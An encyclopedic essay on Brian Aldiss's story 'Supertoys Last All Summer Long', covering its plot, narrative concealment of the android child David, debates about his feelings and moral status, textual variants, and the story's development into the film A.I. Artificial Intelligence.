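# Brian Aldiss's "Supertoys Last All Summer Long" and the artificial child

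## The 1969 story and how it hides what David is

"Supertoys Last All Summer Long", a short story by the English science-fiction writer Brian Aldiss, appeared in *Harper's Bazaar* in 1969. It is about David, a small boy who loves his mother and cannot find the words to tell her. On the last page the reader learns that David is a machine, which he does not know. The story later gave Stanley Kubrick and Steven Spielberg the starting point for the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). Readers have since argued about whether David feels anything and what his owners owe him if he does.

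Aldiss (1925–2017) published more than 370 short stories, according to "Aldiss, Brian W" in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction*, as well as novels such as *Non-Stop* and *Hothouse*. He was also a critic, and in *Billion Year Spree* (1973) he traced science fiction back to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, another story about a maker who rejects what he has made.

Sources disagree about when the story first appeared. Aldiss's official site, which reprints it in full, gives 1967. But the story index of *Locus*, the science-fiction trade magazine, lists it in *Harper's Bazaar* for December 1969, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives the same month, so 1967 is almost certainly a mistake. It appeared in the magazine's British edition, with a hyphen in the title, "Super-Toys". Aldiss included the story in his collection *The Moment of Eclipse* (1970) and again in a 1988 retrospective. Author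 Wars' bibliographic entry *Super-Toys Last All Summer Long (play)* also lists a play, published in *Science Fiction Blues* (1988), a book of Aldiss's stage readings. In 2001 the story became the title piece of a new collection, with two sequels Aldiss wrote about thirty years after the original, "Supertoys When Winter Comes" and "Supertoys in Other Seasons". Kelly (2001) pointed out in a *Locus* review, *A.I. as Brian Aldiss Would Have It?*, that until then the story had been reprinted only in a couple of Aldiss's own collections.

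### The world and the plot

Three quarters of the overcrowded world are starving. The rich minority struggles with obesity and controls it with the Crosswell Tape, an artificial tapeworm that lives in the small intestine and lets its host eat up to fifty percent more without gaining weight. Couples need a permit to have a child, and the Ministry of Population awards permits by lottery. The Swintons, a well-off couple, live half a kilometre above the ground in a flat with no windows to the outside, because nobody wants to look at what is out there. A projection system called Whologram surrounds them with a Georgian mansion and a rose garden where it is always summer. When Monica Swinton tires of the garden, she retunes her windows to show the crowded city centre with the sound turned down, which must also be a projection.

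Henry Swinton runs Synthank, the company that makes the tapeworm. It sells synthetic life-forms, which are made of artificial flesh and are all stupid. Its miniature dinosaurs have also been a success. Super-toys, also on the market, are plastic machines with small computers for brains, and Henry describes them as "without life". His new product, the serving-man, combines artificial flesh with a computer in the skull.

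Aldiss cuts back and forth between Henry's launch lunch and the flat. The story opens in the garden, where Monica, twenty-nine, picks a rose and shows it to David. He grins, takes it without a word and runs off to float it in his paddling pool, with his sandals still on. "She had tried to love him" is a paragraph of its own. She brings him in to change his shoes, he slips away, and she sits alone. At the lunch, Henry stands and begins to introduce the serving-man.

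In the nursery, David is struggling with a letter to his mother and asks his talking bear, Teddy, how you tell real things from things that aren't. When Monica calls up the stairs, Teddy comes down and says David has gone into the garden. When she questions it, the bear admits that David told it to say so. She asks it why she and David can't communicate. "David's upstairs," it answers, and she sees that she could go up and take him in her arms, but she hesitates. Across town, Henry finishes his speech by promising that his company's machines will end loneliness. David, meanwhile, has crept outside with a satchel. He watches his mother through the living-room window. Her blank face frightens him, and he suggests to Teddy that they run away. While they are on the lawn, Monica does go up to the nursery. She opens his desk, finds dozens of unfinished letters to her, and bursts into tears.

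Then Henry comes home with a serving-man, and Monica throws her arms round Henry. The afternoon post has brought the news that they have won the parenthood lottery, after waiting four years, and can conceive a child at once. They dance about the room until they notice David and Teddy staring in from the garden. They turn serious and wonder what to do about the two of them. Monica says Teddy works well, but David's "verbal communication center" is still giving trouble, and she thinks he will have to go back to the factory again. Henry agrees, adds that they will see how David does before the baby is born, and takes her to look at the serving-man. In the garden, David picks a pink rose for his pillow because it reminds him of Mummy.

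### How the narration misleads

Aldiss hides the fact that David is a machine by making it obvious that Teddy is one. The narrator describes Teddy as a device from the moment he appears: David's voice activates him, a small computer inside him works through its program, and Monica feels the vibration of a motor when she carries him. The narrator also wavers between "he" and "it" for the bear. David, by contrast, is "the boy" and Monica's "son", always "he", and the narrator reports his fear and fascination as plainly as Monica's boredom. So a first-time reader takes the household to be a mother, a child and a toy. The order of the scenes supports this reading, because Henry mentions "super-toys" at the very end of the first half of his speech, and the next scene opens in the nursery with Teddy, who fits the description exactly. The reader seems to have no reason to look for a second super-toy,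 though the title is plural.

Hooley's *What's Past is Prologue*, an essay from the year of the film, describes first-time readers as dreading a Frankenstein moment in which the bear runs amok. Because they are watching Teddy, they don't notice what David is. In Hooley's view, the surprise about David then distracts them in the same way from the parents and what the arrangement is doing to them.

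The disclosure takes only a few lines of dialogue, in which Henry asks whether David is malfunctioning and Monica mentions the faulty speech unit and the factory. The narrator never confirms it explicitly, and a moment later still writes of "boy and bear". Aldiss also doesn't say what David is made of. Henry has told his guests that no earlier synthetic life-form had any intelligence, so David is most likely a super-toy, a plastic machine like Teddy but far more elaborate.

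The early scenes contain hints that are easier to see on rereading. David hates his psychiatrist, who "makes me feel I'm not real". This sounds at first like an unhappy child's way of talking, but a rereader may suspect that the psychiatrist knew what he was. Teddy tells David that his mother is lonely and "That's why she had you", which could describe a birth or a purchase equally well. Monica snaps at the bear for calling her Mummy, which is also David's word for her. David grins instead of answering, ignores her calls and cannot get past the first line of a letter. These silences look like shyness or sulking, but they match the fault that Monica reports at the end.

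David's age is also odd. He is three, yet he writes letters and wonders aloud whether time is real. Readers should be able to work out from the lottery that he isn't the Swintons' natural son, because the couple have waited four years for permission to have a child and a natural three-year-old would have been born during the wait. Few will work this out in the few lines before Aldiss reveals it.

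David never learns what he is in the 1969 story. He asks Teddy whether the two of them are real, and the bear, which "specialized in comfort", assures him that they are. At the end he is close enough to see his parents celebrating, but Aldiss gives no sign that he hears them discuss the factory. He then doubts them rather than himself, asking whether Mummy and Daddy are real. He finds out in "Supertoys When Winter Comes", where, as Kelly recounts, Monica tells him in a fit of anger and he sees the proof in Teddy's cracked plastic face. Summaries that combine the three stories can easily suggest that he finds out in the first. The 1969 story doesn't explain David's ignorance, but Aldiss later did. In an interview recorded in 2014 (*Stanley Kubrick's house*), he said that David "is programmed to think of himself as a small boy".

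### Did Aldiss revise it?

Descriptions of the story do not all match. In the text on Aldiss's official site, David is three, and Henry promises that future models will have a link to a "World Data Network". Kelly's review of the 2001 collection and Baldo's *Um robô simulacro* (2012), a Portuguese-language study that also uses that collection, both give his age as five. Kelly also attributes the term "Ambient", roughly what people now call the internet, to the first story.

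One source appears to support the opposite view. The Worlds Without End catalogue page for the 2001 collection *Supertoys Last All Summer Long* reproduces the whole title story under a 2001 copyright line, and in that text David is three and the network is the World Data Network. But the text shares small typing errors with the one on the official site, including a missing space before Teddy's name in the same line of dialogue. Both almost certainly derive from a single electronic copy, which may not have come from the 2001 book.

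Quoting by page number from the earlier retrospective, Hooley gives David's age as three in print and five in a staged reading at a conference the year before. So the older David existed on stage by 2000, and Aldiss most likely carried him over into the new collection. The word "Ambient" is less certain. Baldo treats the internet-like network as new in the second story, a sign of how the real world had changed in thirty years, and Kelly, who was reviewing all three stories at once, may have moved the word from one to another. Comparing the 2001 printing with the magazine would settle it.

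None of this alters what David is or how the reader finds out, though a boy who writes letters at five is less obviously artificial than one who writes them at three. One change in the staged reading does matter. Hooley reports that after the talk of the factory, Henry said they would sell David off and keep Teddy. The printed text has no such line. There the Swintons plan to have David repaired and then see how he does. That is ominous, but critics who write that the couple have already decided to get rid of him go further than the text.

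### Seeming to feel and feeling

Two terms are useful for arguing about David: sentience and moral status. Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. A dog with a broken leg is sentient if the leg hurts it. A being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, so that others can wrong it. Hooley writes that it is one thing to abuse a fine automobile, "but a dog deserves better". Someone who wrecks a car may wrong its owner but not the car, and Henry plainly treats David like the car. On a widely held view, sentience is enough for moral status, because a creature that can suffer has at least an interest in not suffering. People disagree about whether anything without sentience can have moral status too.

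David gives many of the outward signs of sentience. He declares love, takes fright and complains of being lonely. But different causes can produce the same signs. A frightened child says he is scared because he is, while a machine might say so because its makers knew what frightened children say and built it to match. People rarely worry about this with each other, because they share the same kind of body and origin, and each knows from their own case what usually causes such words. That argument is much weaker for a product whose whole purpose is to resemble a child. Still, the fact that a company built David does not settle whether he feels anything, since a manufacturer might build something that feels, on purpose or by accident.

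Aldiss had already made a cruel joke of this in "Comic Inferno", a story from the early 1960s reprinted in *The Complete Short Stories* (Aldiss, 2015). A publisher named Freud, who insists that robots have no feelings, whips his robot servant, Bucket. He orders Bucket to say that he feels it, and Bucket says so. He then orders Bucket to cry out, and Bucket imitates a cry of pain, carefully timing it to the blows. By the end Freud is shouting that he knows it hurts. He has half convinced himself, although Bucket's words are worthless as evidence because he would have said them on command whether or not anything hurt.

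The story never shows anyone ordering David to love his mother, which makes his case harder to dismiss than Bucket's. His behaviour also leads the reader to take his feelings for granted for nearly the whole story, and it is exactly the same after the disclosure. Monica has known from the start what he is, and his letters still make her cry. As Hooley observes, David affects the household just as a troubled child would, whether or not he is sentient.

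## What the text shows about David's feelings and his treatment

### The letters

The best evidence that David has feelings is the pile of letters in his desk. Aldiss quotes eight of the dozens there, all to his mother and all unfinished. Four break off as David tries to put into words how much he loves her or she loves him. He asks whether she loves him "as much", says he loves her so much that "some times", asks her to guess how much, and in the last stops at "how much how ever so much". Three others stop at Teddy's name. David loves Teddy in one of them and hates him in another, and in the third he tells his mother that he is her little boy and Teddy isn't. The remaining letter breaks off after he mentions the sunshine.

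David's letters to Monica read like the work of a jealous, worried child. He has some reason for jealousy, since Teddy calls her "Mummy" too. He also keeps telling her things most children take for granted, such as that she is "really" his mother and he is her only son. Christensen (2023), in *Loneliness in Science Fiction*, thinks David is reassuring himself because Monica doesn't make him feel that he is her son. His other behaviour fits this. He hides from her, tells Teddy that he is lonely and no good, and ends the day wanting a rose for his pillow. Hooley points out that a company could have programmed David to pick flowers for his mother, but he picks this one for himself, as a reminder of someone he can't have. That is evidence against a very crude program, though a designer who wanted a convincing child might have thought of it too.

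Monica's explanation is that David's "verbal communication center" is giving trouble. A machine that could begin a sentence but not complete it would produce exactly these pages. It would write a greeting and a declaration of love, stall where a comparison or a consequence had to follow, and start again on a new sheet. When Teddy tells David that his latest attempt sounds fine, David answers that it "isn't quite right". That answer could come from a child who can't find words for what he feels, or from an error check that rejects every draft.

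Christensen at one point treats David's letters as a sign that he cannot depart from his programming, but elsewhere she argues that he starts them cheerfully and stops whenever he gets near a feeling that matters. She guesses that the first letter would have gone on to ask whether Monica loves him as much as a real son. The guess is attractive, but David does write that he hates Teddy, so he can express at least one ugly feeling in writing.

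David never speaks aloud to either parent in the story, but he talks fluently to Teddy, which counts against a general breakdown of speech. He can even ask, "If she loved me, then why can't I talk to her?" The trouble appears only when he addresses his mother, and a parent who met only silence might well blame the speech unit. Shyness or fear is therefore more likely than a simple fault, but not certain, because the manufacturer could have given David separate machinery for dealing with his owners, and that could be what is failing.

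Even if Monica is right that David's communication is faulty, that doesn't show he has nothing to communicate. People who lose their speech after a stroke still love their families. Kelly reads David this way, as having a genuine though artificial love that his primitive mind can't fully express. So the malfunction is weak evidence that David feels nothing, but it does make his broken-off sentences less useful as evidence that he feels a great deal.

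Within one afternoon, Monica cries over David's letters and then tells Henry that David has a fault, without mentioning the letters. *Microreading* (2020), a student essay by Villamarin, offers two explanations for her tears: David's attempts to say that he loves her may have moved her, or she may be heartbroken that he needs fixing yet again. Aldiss does not indicate which is right, and she could easily be crying for both reasons.

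### Teddy, the serving-man and David

The narrator describes the story's three talking machines very differently. In Teddy's case, the narrator shows the mechanism. When David can't think what to write, a computer inside the bear works through its "program of possibilities", and Teddy suggests crayon. When David doesn't reply, Teddy repeats the suggestion word for word.

Teddy's lie about the garden is really David's, since the bear's own circuits are "too simple for artifice". David must have worked out what his mother would believe if she heard it from the bear. This is good evidence of intelligence, but only indirect evidence of feeling, through his wish to avoid her.

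Teddy is also an unreliable source on anyone's feelings. He tells Monica that David loves her, and a little later he tells David that his mother loves him. The opening scene has already shown that she tried to love David and apparently failed. If Teddy reassures David regardless of the facts, he would probably have done the same for Monica.

The difference between the two toys is clearest when they discuss what is real. David asks how to tell, and Teddy "shuffled its alternatives" before answering that real things are good. David tests this by wondering whether time is good. He remembers his mother complaining that time went by her, and asks if time is real. Teddy replies that clocks are real, and that Mummy has clocks, so she must like them. David has found a hard case for a bad definition and asked the right next question, while Teddy has moved from "time" to a related household object.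 At the end of the story, when David asks whether his parents are real, Teddy says that nobody knows what "real" really means. Villamarin finds this answer deeper and more genuine, as if Teddy had grown a little wiser. But Teddy immediately suggests going indoors, which a person or a machine might also do to avoid a question they can't answer.

The serving-man is the most advanced product but the worst at conversation. When Henry shows him the illusory garden and asks how he likes it, he replies that roses sometimes get black spot. Henry says that these roses come with a guarantee, and the serving-man recommends buying goods with guarantees. Each time he picks up one word and says something true about it without answering Henry. The anonymous blog review *Supertoys Last All Summer Long by Brian Aldiss review time* (2010) uses this exchange to argue that androids don't understand what people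 say to them, and concludes that David deserves as much love as the family toaster. But the serving-man's failures aren't evidence about David, who doesn't talk like that. The reviewer also says that androids can't learn from a conversation, but David does something very like that when he adopts Teddy's definition.

The narrator describes no mechanism in David and reports his thoughts and feelings directly, for example that Monica's blank face "scared him". These reports continue after the reader learns that David is artificial, and in the story's last sentence the rose reminds him of Mummy. Within the fiction, this is the strongest evidence there is that he has feelings, because a narrator can state what a character feels, which no observer of a real machine could do.

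Even the narrator's description of David as "scared" may not be conclusive. The same narrator calls Monica "his mother" and gives David an age, as if he had been born, so the narrator may be going along with the household's pretence in calling him scared too. But Aldiss never signals this, and most readers will reasonably take the narrator at his word.

Dorrit Cohn argued in 1978 that only fiction shows other minds from the inside. Her critics reply that minds are also visible in what people do, as Bernini explains in *The Opacity of Fictional Minds*. For most characters, behaviour and the narrator's inside view support each other. But David's behaviour might have been designed to look like feeling, so readers have to rely almost entirely on the narrator's inside view.

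Aldiss also gives the reader this view before there is any reason to distrust it, so by the time the factory comes up, most readers have sympathized with David for several pages and have to decide whether to take that sympathy back. Collard, in *'Supertoys Last All Summer Long' by Brian Aldiss*, remembers reading the story as an unhappy teenager and brooding for days about his own place in his family. Such sympathy may not change readers' opinions of machines, however. Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023), in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, ran two experiments in which people took the perspective of a farmed pig or an artificial entity, and found no evidence of an overall effect on their moral attitudes. A short story that hides what its hero is might work better than an instruction to imagine being a machine, but that needs its own test.

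None of this is evidence that a machine built like David would feel anything. Erik Hoel, in an extract from *The World Behind the World* (2023) published by Nautilus, writes that the problem of other minds doesn't exist in novels, because a novelist can refer to rage as directly as to a table. David is frightened because Aldiss wrote that he was, and Aldiss could have written the same about a toaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) describes how he caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In a discussion of brain-computer interfaces, he had defended the abilities of a character in a Vernor Vinge novel on the grounds that the man had lost most of his hardware. He then realized he could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to depict the character that way. David's fear likewise shows only what Aldiss chose to imagine.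 It can help a reader see what would be at stake if a machine did feel, but not how likely that is.

### Is Henry's speech a contradiction?

While Henry launches the serving-man as the first intelligent synthetic life-form, David is at home asking whether time is real. It seems odd that the company celebrates a machine that talks about black spot when its managing director already owns one that worries about such questions.

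In *Plumbing Stanley Kubrick*, his memoir of working on the film project, Watson calls the story "either highly contradictory or ambiguous depending on one's point of view". He doesn't say which parts he means, but a contradiction can arise from his summary, which describes David as a "synthetic toddler" and Teddy as a robot. If David is one of the synthetic life-forms, Henry is wrong to say that none of them had intelligence before the serving-man.

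The contradiction mostly disappears if David is a super-toy. *Brian Aldiss' "Super-Toys Last All Summer Long"* (2011), a reader's blog post, treats him as one, like Teddy. On this reading, the companies in this world have had two separate product lines, unintelligent flesh and computerized plastic, and Henry's breakthrough is to have put a computer into the flesh. The narrator later supports this division by saying that synthetic life-forms are less than ten years old, while "the old android mechanicals" go back nearly sixteen. An android is a machine in human form, so human-shaped mechanicals existed well before the serving-man, and David could be a recent one.

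Henry also says that "we can create life but not intelligence", which is hard to reconcile with David's inventing lies. He may mean only that nobody has made a living thing that thinks, or he may be exaggerating for the product launch. He may also not know what David can do, since they never speak in the story. Hooley suggests that David is a prototype and that the company is making a better product than it realizes. The text doesn't call David a prototype, but it partly explains why the newer machine, the serving-man, seems duller. Henry says that it has "a controlled amount of intelligence" because people would be afraid of a human brain. Customers might not fear a three-year-old in the same way.

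The text is ambiguous about David's feelings, since it supports more than one answer. Aldiss doesn't say what David is made of, but one reading fills that gap better than the other. "Contradictory" is too strong a word in either case.

Henry's phrase "without life" also leaves open whether David is sentient. Henry's paradox depends on distinguishing life from intelligence, though Christensen thinks that people in the story's world confuse the two. By life Henry means flesh. His best-selling living product is a tapeworm, which he calls the most stupid of all. Saying that David isn't alive in this sense means that he is plastic. Henry doesn't ask whether a plastic thing could be sentient.

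### What the Swintons think David is owed

The adults settle David's position in a few lines, judging only that Teddy "works well" and David doesn't. Neither asks whether David is unhappy, although Monica has just read his letters. They also don't consider that he might have moral status, in which case sending him away could wrong him.

Teddy is the only character who responds to David's misery as a feeling, telling him to see the psychiatrist again if he feels so bad. Monica wants him to go back to the factory, and she too says "again". David would go to the psychiatrist as a patient and to the factory as a machine, though the two visits may not be very different. Christensen supposes that the psychiatrist asks the sort of questions a programmer would ask. Villamarin wonders whether the psychiatrist visits happened at all or are false memories implanted at the factory. That seems unlikely,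 since Teddy brings them up first, unless Teddy's memory was altered too.

On the day of the story, the Swintons win permission to have a baby, and Henry immediately gives David a deadline, saying that they will see how he does "before the baby's born". David himself is no different that day, and his speech was already giving trouble. While the couple couldn't have a child, a faulty substitute was better than none. The 2011 blog post compares him to Ishmael, the son Abraham has by the servant Hagar when his wife Sarah despairs of having a child. Once Sarah has Isaac, she has Hagar and Ishmael driven out. Nobody doubts that Ishmael can suffer, yet his family still treats him as a stopgap, so better evidence of David's feelings might not have saved him.

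### Monica's part

Monica is lonely too. The other directors' wives are at the lunch, but Henry says she prefers to stay at home "thinking beautiful thoughts". The reader has just seen her stop thinking and merely sit. She considers painting, calling her friends, waiting for Henry or playing with David, but does none of these. Aldiss then cuts to Henry promising that the serving-man will cure loneliness because he will "always answer" and never get bored.

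Monica's life at home is a fair test of that promise. Teddy always answers her, but she soon asks herself why she is wasting time on a machine. She wants to reach David, who hardly ever answers. Having something to talk to doesn't help much if it can't become close to you. Henry's cure, as Christensen observes, deals only with the surface of loneliness.

Hooley therefore sees Monica as a victim too. In her account, Henry gives his wife a David, a Teddy and a serving-man as he might give her a dog or a luxury car, and uses her as an "experimental Mummy" without foreseeing that it will make her cry. The text doesn't say that David was Henry's gift, and Teddy says Monica had David because she was lonely. But Henry does bring the serving-man home without asking her, so Hooley's guess fits his behavior. Christensen adds a reason why Monica might fail to love David however hard she tries: he constantly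 reminds her of the child she isn't allowed to have.

Other readers judge Monica more harshly. *Speed and Stasis*, a chapter of Charles Thorpe's *Necroculture* (2016), describes a boy desperate to please his "narcissistic human 'mother'". Some readers even suspect that she is a machine herself. Christensen's hints include her beauty, in a story where beautiful things tend to be artificial, the way she stops completely in her tracks, and the light she seems to give off when she greets Henry. The 2011 blogger replied to commenters who had the same idea that the lottery win makes it unlikely, because the couple expect to conceive a child. Christensen claims more cautiously that Monica is robot-like rather than a robot, and that Aldiss, perhaps unconsciously, uses this likeness to dehumanize a woman who fails as a mother.

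Collard credits Aldiss with anticipating the isolation of women in a world run by men, but finds the story badly dated on female agency. Monica has no work, her husband and his neighbour discuss her looks over lunch, and her despair ends as soon as she gets a pregnancy permit. Some of this is satire. The line about beautiful thoughts makes Henry look foolish, and Aldiss is plainly mocking the husbands when he writes of "wives whose husbands are away improving the world". But the narrator, not Henry, introduces Monica as "of graceful shape and lambent eye", and the only thing Aldiss has her want is a child.

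The text also only partly supports reading Monica as a victim. Hooley says that she takes the easy way out and follows Henry's lead, and Henry does introduce the word "malfunctioning". But Monica proposes sending David back to the factory, and Henry only agrees.

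## How Aldiss, Kubrick and Spielberg developed the story

### Aldiss on his own story

In the Locus interview *Brian Aldiss* (2000), Aldiss said that David thinks he is "a perfect little boy", but that his mother doesn't love him and he can't please her however he tries. Aldiss did not share the Swintons' view that the trouble lay in David's speech unit.

In the same interview, Aldiss said that as a boy he could never please his mother. He thought the story probably came from this, though it hadn't occurred to him when he wrote it, and he wondered whether Kubrick had had such a mother too. He was in his seventies by then, explaining a story he had written in his forties. But he evidently took the explanation seriously, since he called his foreword to the 2001 collection "Attempting to Please". If he was right, he gave David his own childhood unhappiness, which may be why David's letters are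 so convincing.

Aldiss described the story as "somewhat intellectual", and its idea came from a 1960s theory. He told BBC News, in *The mind behind AI* (2001), that people then thought the brain worked roughly like a computer and took dreams as a sign that it was downloading data. Christopher Evans, the scientist who commissioned the story for the magazine's Christmas issue, championed that theory of dreams. If the theory was true, Aldiss said, one could easily imagine programming an android boy to believe that he was real and that he loved his mother.

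Taken literally, the remark leaves open whether David's love is real, because a machine could believe that it loved someone and be wrong. Aldiss was talking to a reporter and probably meant only that the makers had programmed both the belief and the love. Even so, he was adding to the story, which never explains where David's love comes from. He had also just seen the film, in which love is a product feature, and this may have affected his memory.

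By then Aldiss no longer expected anyone to build a David. He told Locus that he and the mathematician Roger Penrose, with whom he had written the novel *White Mars*, agreed that present-day machines would not achieve artificial intelligence. He thought people who used the term really meant artificial consciousness. He believed that consciousness was interwoven with the body, and "you don't get that sort of thing with a robot", but he allowed that he might change his mind once people understood their own consciousness. A web page about the film, *AI*, reports that he wrote in a *New Scientist* essay of September 2001 that the prospect of programming consciousness seemed more distant than ever.

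Aldiss told the BBC that the essence of the story was "love and the failure of love". In 2014 he said that the essence, in a way, was that summer doesn't last forever. Kubrick added David's wish to become something else, which is in neither of Aldiss's accounts.

### The quarrel over Pinocchio

Kubrick contacted Aldiss after seeing a footnote in *Billion Year Spree* that called him the great science-fiction writer of the age. Aldiss (1999) recalled in *A script odyssey* that they first had lunch in 1976. In August 1982 Kubrick wrote that he still liked the story but had no ideas for it, and that his subconscious didn't seem to work on things it didn't own. Aldiss signed the contract that November. When he arrived to start work, Kubrick gave him an illustrated copy of *Pinocchio*, Carlo Collodi's tale of a wooden puppet who becomes a real boy with the help of a fairy. Kubrick wanted David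 to become human too, and wanted the Blue Fairy to appear on screen. Aldiss wrote that he "could not or would not see the parallels".

Aldiss's objections were mostly literary. He told Locus that turning David into a real boy wasn't science fiction. He wanted Kubrick to make a new myth to rival *Dr. Strangelove* and *2001*, and in the foreword he advised writers never to rewrite old fairy stories consciously. He also thought his story was unsuited to an epic. He said it looks inward, unlike Arthur C. Clarke's outward-looking "The Sentinel", which Kubrick had expanded into *2001*.

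The choice also matters for David's moral status, because a boy who has to become real has something missing. In Kubrick's plan, David accepts that he isn't good enough as he is and sets off to find someone who can repair him, so in a sense he agrees with the people who rejected him. In the 1969 story, he wants the love his mother doesn't give him. Nothing suggests that a body of flesh would help, and no change in David would be sure to make her love him.

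Kubrick's Pinocchio plot does have some basis in the story, where David asks whether he is real and hates the psychiatrist for making him feel that he isn't. Aldiss half admits this when he says "would not." The plot also has an odd side effect, since an audience that believes a machine longs to be real must accept that the machine already has longings.

Kubrick's papers suggest that he intended a link between David's love and his inner life. Melia's *The Post-Kubrickian*, a study based on the Kubrick archive, quotes a speech from the project's story material in which David's maker, Professor Hobby, proposes that love will give robots "a kind of subconscious, a deeper level of desire and dream". In Hobby's theory, a robot's inner life develops from its love.

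### The writers

Aldiss's first efforts included a spy plot involving Russian intelligence. His son Tim Aldiss writes in *Brian Aldiss, Supertoys, and the Long Shadow of Kubrick's A.I.*, which summarizes a lecture by the Kubrick scholar Filippo Ulivieri, that this strayed from what Kubrick cared about, a robot boy who longs for his mother's love. Tim Aldiss also relays Ulivieri's account of which writers came next. Bob Shaw, a science-fiction writer from Northern Ireland, worked on the project briefly in 1989. Aldiss returned in 1990 with a treatment that gave Monica a biological son and put New York under water. Watson took over the same year and stayed into 1991, and Kubrick later hired the novelist Sara Maitland to make the story coherent. Kubrick set the project aside in 1996 to make *Eyes Wide Shut*.

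Each writer had to guess what Kubrick wanted. John Baxter's biography of Kubrick, excerpted online in *Stanley Kubrick, Brian Aldiss and A.I. (Part One)*, describes how Kubrick told Shaw that the butler was the key to the story. Shaw wrote the character a large part, and a week later Kubrick asked what all this stuff about the butler was. Kubrick was firmer with Watson about the machines' dialogue, which had to be simple and literal to keep the pathos. He told Watson to study Peter Sellers as the childlike gardener in *Being There*. So the film project moved away from the boy who asks whether time is real. Watson adds that Kubrick always called the project "Pinocchio" when working with Maitland.

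Aldiss liked one of Kubrick's ideas. In Baxter's account, David's family was to throw him out into Tin City, a skid row where old robots worked until they died, "in a kind of concentration camp". Aldiss thought they were making progress at last. Then he came in one day to learn that Kubrick had rejected the camp and gone back to the Blue Fairy.

Accounts of how Aldiss lost the job conflict. In his own article he is vague about dates, but he was off the project by 1990, after the argument over fairy tales. Baxter reports two sackings, both over travel, as does Sweet in *Brian Aldiss*, a 2001 interview for *The Independent*. In this version, the contract forbade Aldiss to leave the country during the work. He sent Kubrick a postcard from Florida while Kubrick was busy with *The Shining*, came home to find he had been fired, and heard nothing for five years, until a phone call in 1990. This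 can't be quite right, because *The Shining* came out in 1980 and Aldiss dates the contract to 1982. Five years before the call was 1985, which points to *Full Metal Jacket* (1987) instead.

Accounts of Aldiss's departure differ. Kubrick's assistant, Tony Frewin, told Watson that Kubrick had fired Aldiss for faxing "banal crap". In Cafébabel's *Brian Aldiss*, an interview from about 2007, Aldiss says that he resisted the fairy and that Kubrick threw him out after a year. Baxter also places Shaw's involvement after Aldiss's second spell, while Ulivieri places it before. Aldiss repeatedly mentions the fairy when he tells the story, so he and Kubrick surely did disagree about it, whether or not that was why Kubrick fired him.

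### Moravec and the far future

Kubrick gave his writers a second book to read, *Mind Children* (1988), in which the roboticist Hans Moravec presents intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. In *Stanley Kubrick's A.I. film and my Mind Children book* (2001), Moravec divides the film into three parts. He traces the first to Aldiss and the second to *Pinocchio*. In the third, highly advanced robots bring a human back from the dead, an idea Moravec says came from his book.

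The claim is plausible, since both Shaw and Watson received the book from Kubrick along with Aldiss's story. Moravec doesn't say that he worked on the plot. He says he dealt only with Frewin, who contacted him in 1993, and that he sent Frewin draft chapters of his next book. Frewin told him that Kubrick wanted to speak to him but was too busy. Baxter quotes Aldiss as remembering that Kubrick had Moravec tracked down in Japan and questioned him by phone. Moravec records no such call and is unlikely to have forgotten one. Aldiss also told a very similar anecdote about Kubrick summoning the head of Mitsubishi to the phone, so he may have mixed the two up.

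The borrowing changes David's position. In the 1969 story only his owners judge him, but in the film's last part humans are extinct and machines decide what to do with him.

### The two sequels

After Kubrick's death in 1999, Aldiss wondered whether he could get his story back. He could not, because the contract repeatedly included the phrase "in perpetuity", so he continued the story instead.

"Supertoys When Winter Comes", as Kelly summarizes it, takes place after the Swintons' own child has died. David still plays in the garden, which now runs a winter program, and Henry is negotiating to replace synthetic brains with real ones. Monica, whose love David wanted, loses her temper and tells him what he is, ending the ignorance that had protected him in the first story.

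In "Supertoys in Other Seasons", Henry's ambitions have failed. He rescues David from Throwaway Town, a place for obsolete machines that seems much like Tin City, and takes him back to the factory that made him for an upgrade to a neural brain. The Swintons were already planning to send David back there at the end of the first story, but Henry now does it as a kindness. David also meets a thousand replicas of himself.

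The new brain also seems to be a technical version of the Blue Fairy. Kelly finds the scene uncomfortably close to "The Bicentennial Man", Isaac Asimov's story about a robot who gradually becomes human. Aldiss had refused for years to let Kubrick turn David into a real boy, but he eventually gave David a more lifelike brain. The difference, at least in Kelly's summary, is that Henry arranges it and David doesn't go looking for it.

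Aldiss gave differing accounts of how the replicas reached Spielberg. In the interviews of 2000 and 2001, he says that Jan Harlan, Kubrick's brother-in-law and producer, passed the first sequel to Spielberg. Aldiss then wrote to Spielberg with ideas for continuing it, and Spielberg offered to buy one sentence of the letter. Aldiss built a third story around that sentence and sold him the story. Kelly identifies the sentence as the one about the replicas. In *Steven Spielberg steps into the breach*, recorded in 2014, Aldiss instead says that Spielberg asked for his opinion and offered to buy the whole one-page letter. In this version, David sees a production line of himself and "the shock kills him".

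The earlier interviews are the better guide to what Spielberg bought, because they agree with one another and are much closer to the event. The 2014 recording is inaccurate in other ways too. In it, Aldiss says that the film more or less ends at the production line, although the story continues for another two thousand years. He may still have remembered the letter's plot correctly. If so, he first thought that the discovery would kill David, then wrote a story in which David gets a new brain.

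### What the film changes

Spielberg wrote the film from the treatment Kubrick had developed with Watson. In the opening scene, Professor Hobby, whose company makes robots, or mechas, stabs one in the hand in front of his staff. She reports the injury to her hand but doesn't understand when he asks about her feelings. He then proposes a robot child that will love its parents. A colleague asks what responsibility a person would have towards a mecha that genuinely loved them, a question the adults in Aldiss's story never ask. Hobby replies that God created Adam to love him. This doesn't answer her question, and the comparison isn't reassuring, since God expelled Adam from Eden. She asks before anyone has built David, so his makers can't later claim that they didn't foresee the problem.

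In the film, Henry Swinton is now an employee of the company. He brings David home to Monica because their son, Martin, lies frozen with a rare disease. David is polite and slightly eerie until Monica imprints him by reading him a fixed string of words, and he begins to call her Mommy. Nobody can reverse the imprinting, and if the Swintons change their minds, the company will destroy him. The story leaves the origin of David's love open, but in the film Monica triggers it after Henry has told her these terms.

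Martin recovers and comes home, and David soon seems dangerous. He cuts off a lock of Monica's hair at Martin's urging, and after another boy hurts him he clings to Martin and drags him into the swimming pool. These parents have some reason to fear David, who is a nuisance to the Swintons in Aldiss's story. Monica sets out to return him to the company, can't bear to, and leaves him in a forest. Melia found that in the treatment Monica tells David he can come home only when he is a real boy. Spielberg took that out and had her regret not telling him about the world. The change makes her less cruel and leaves David to get the idea of becoming a real boy from *Pinocchio*, which she has read to the boys at home.

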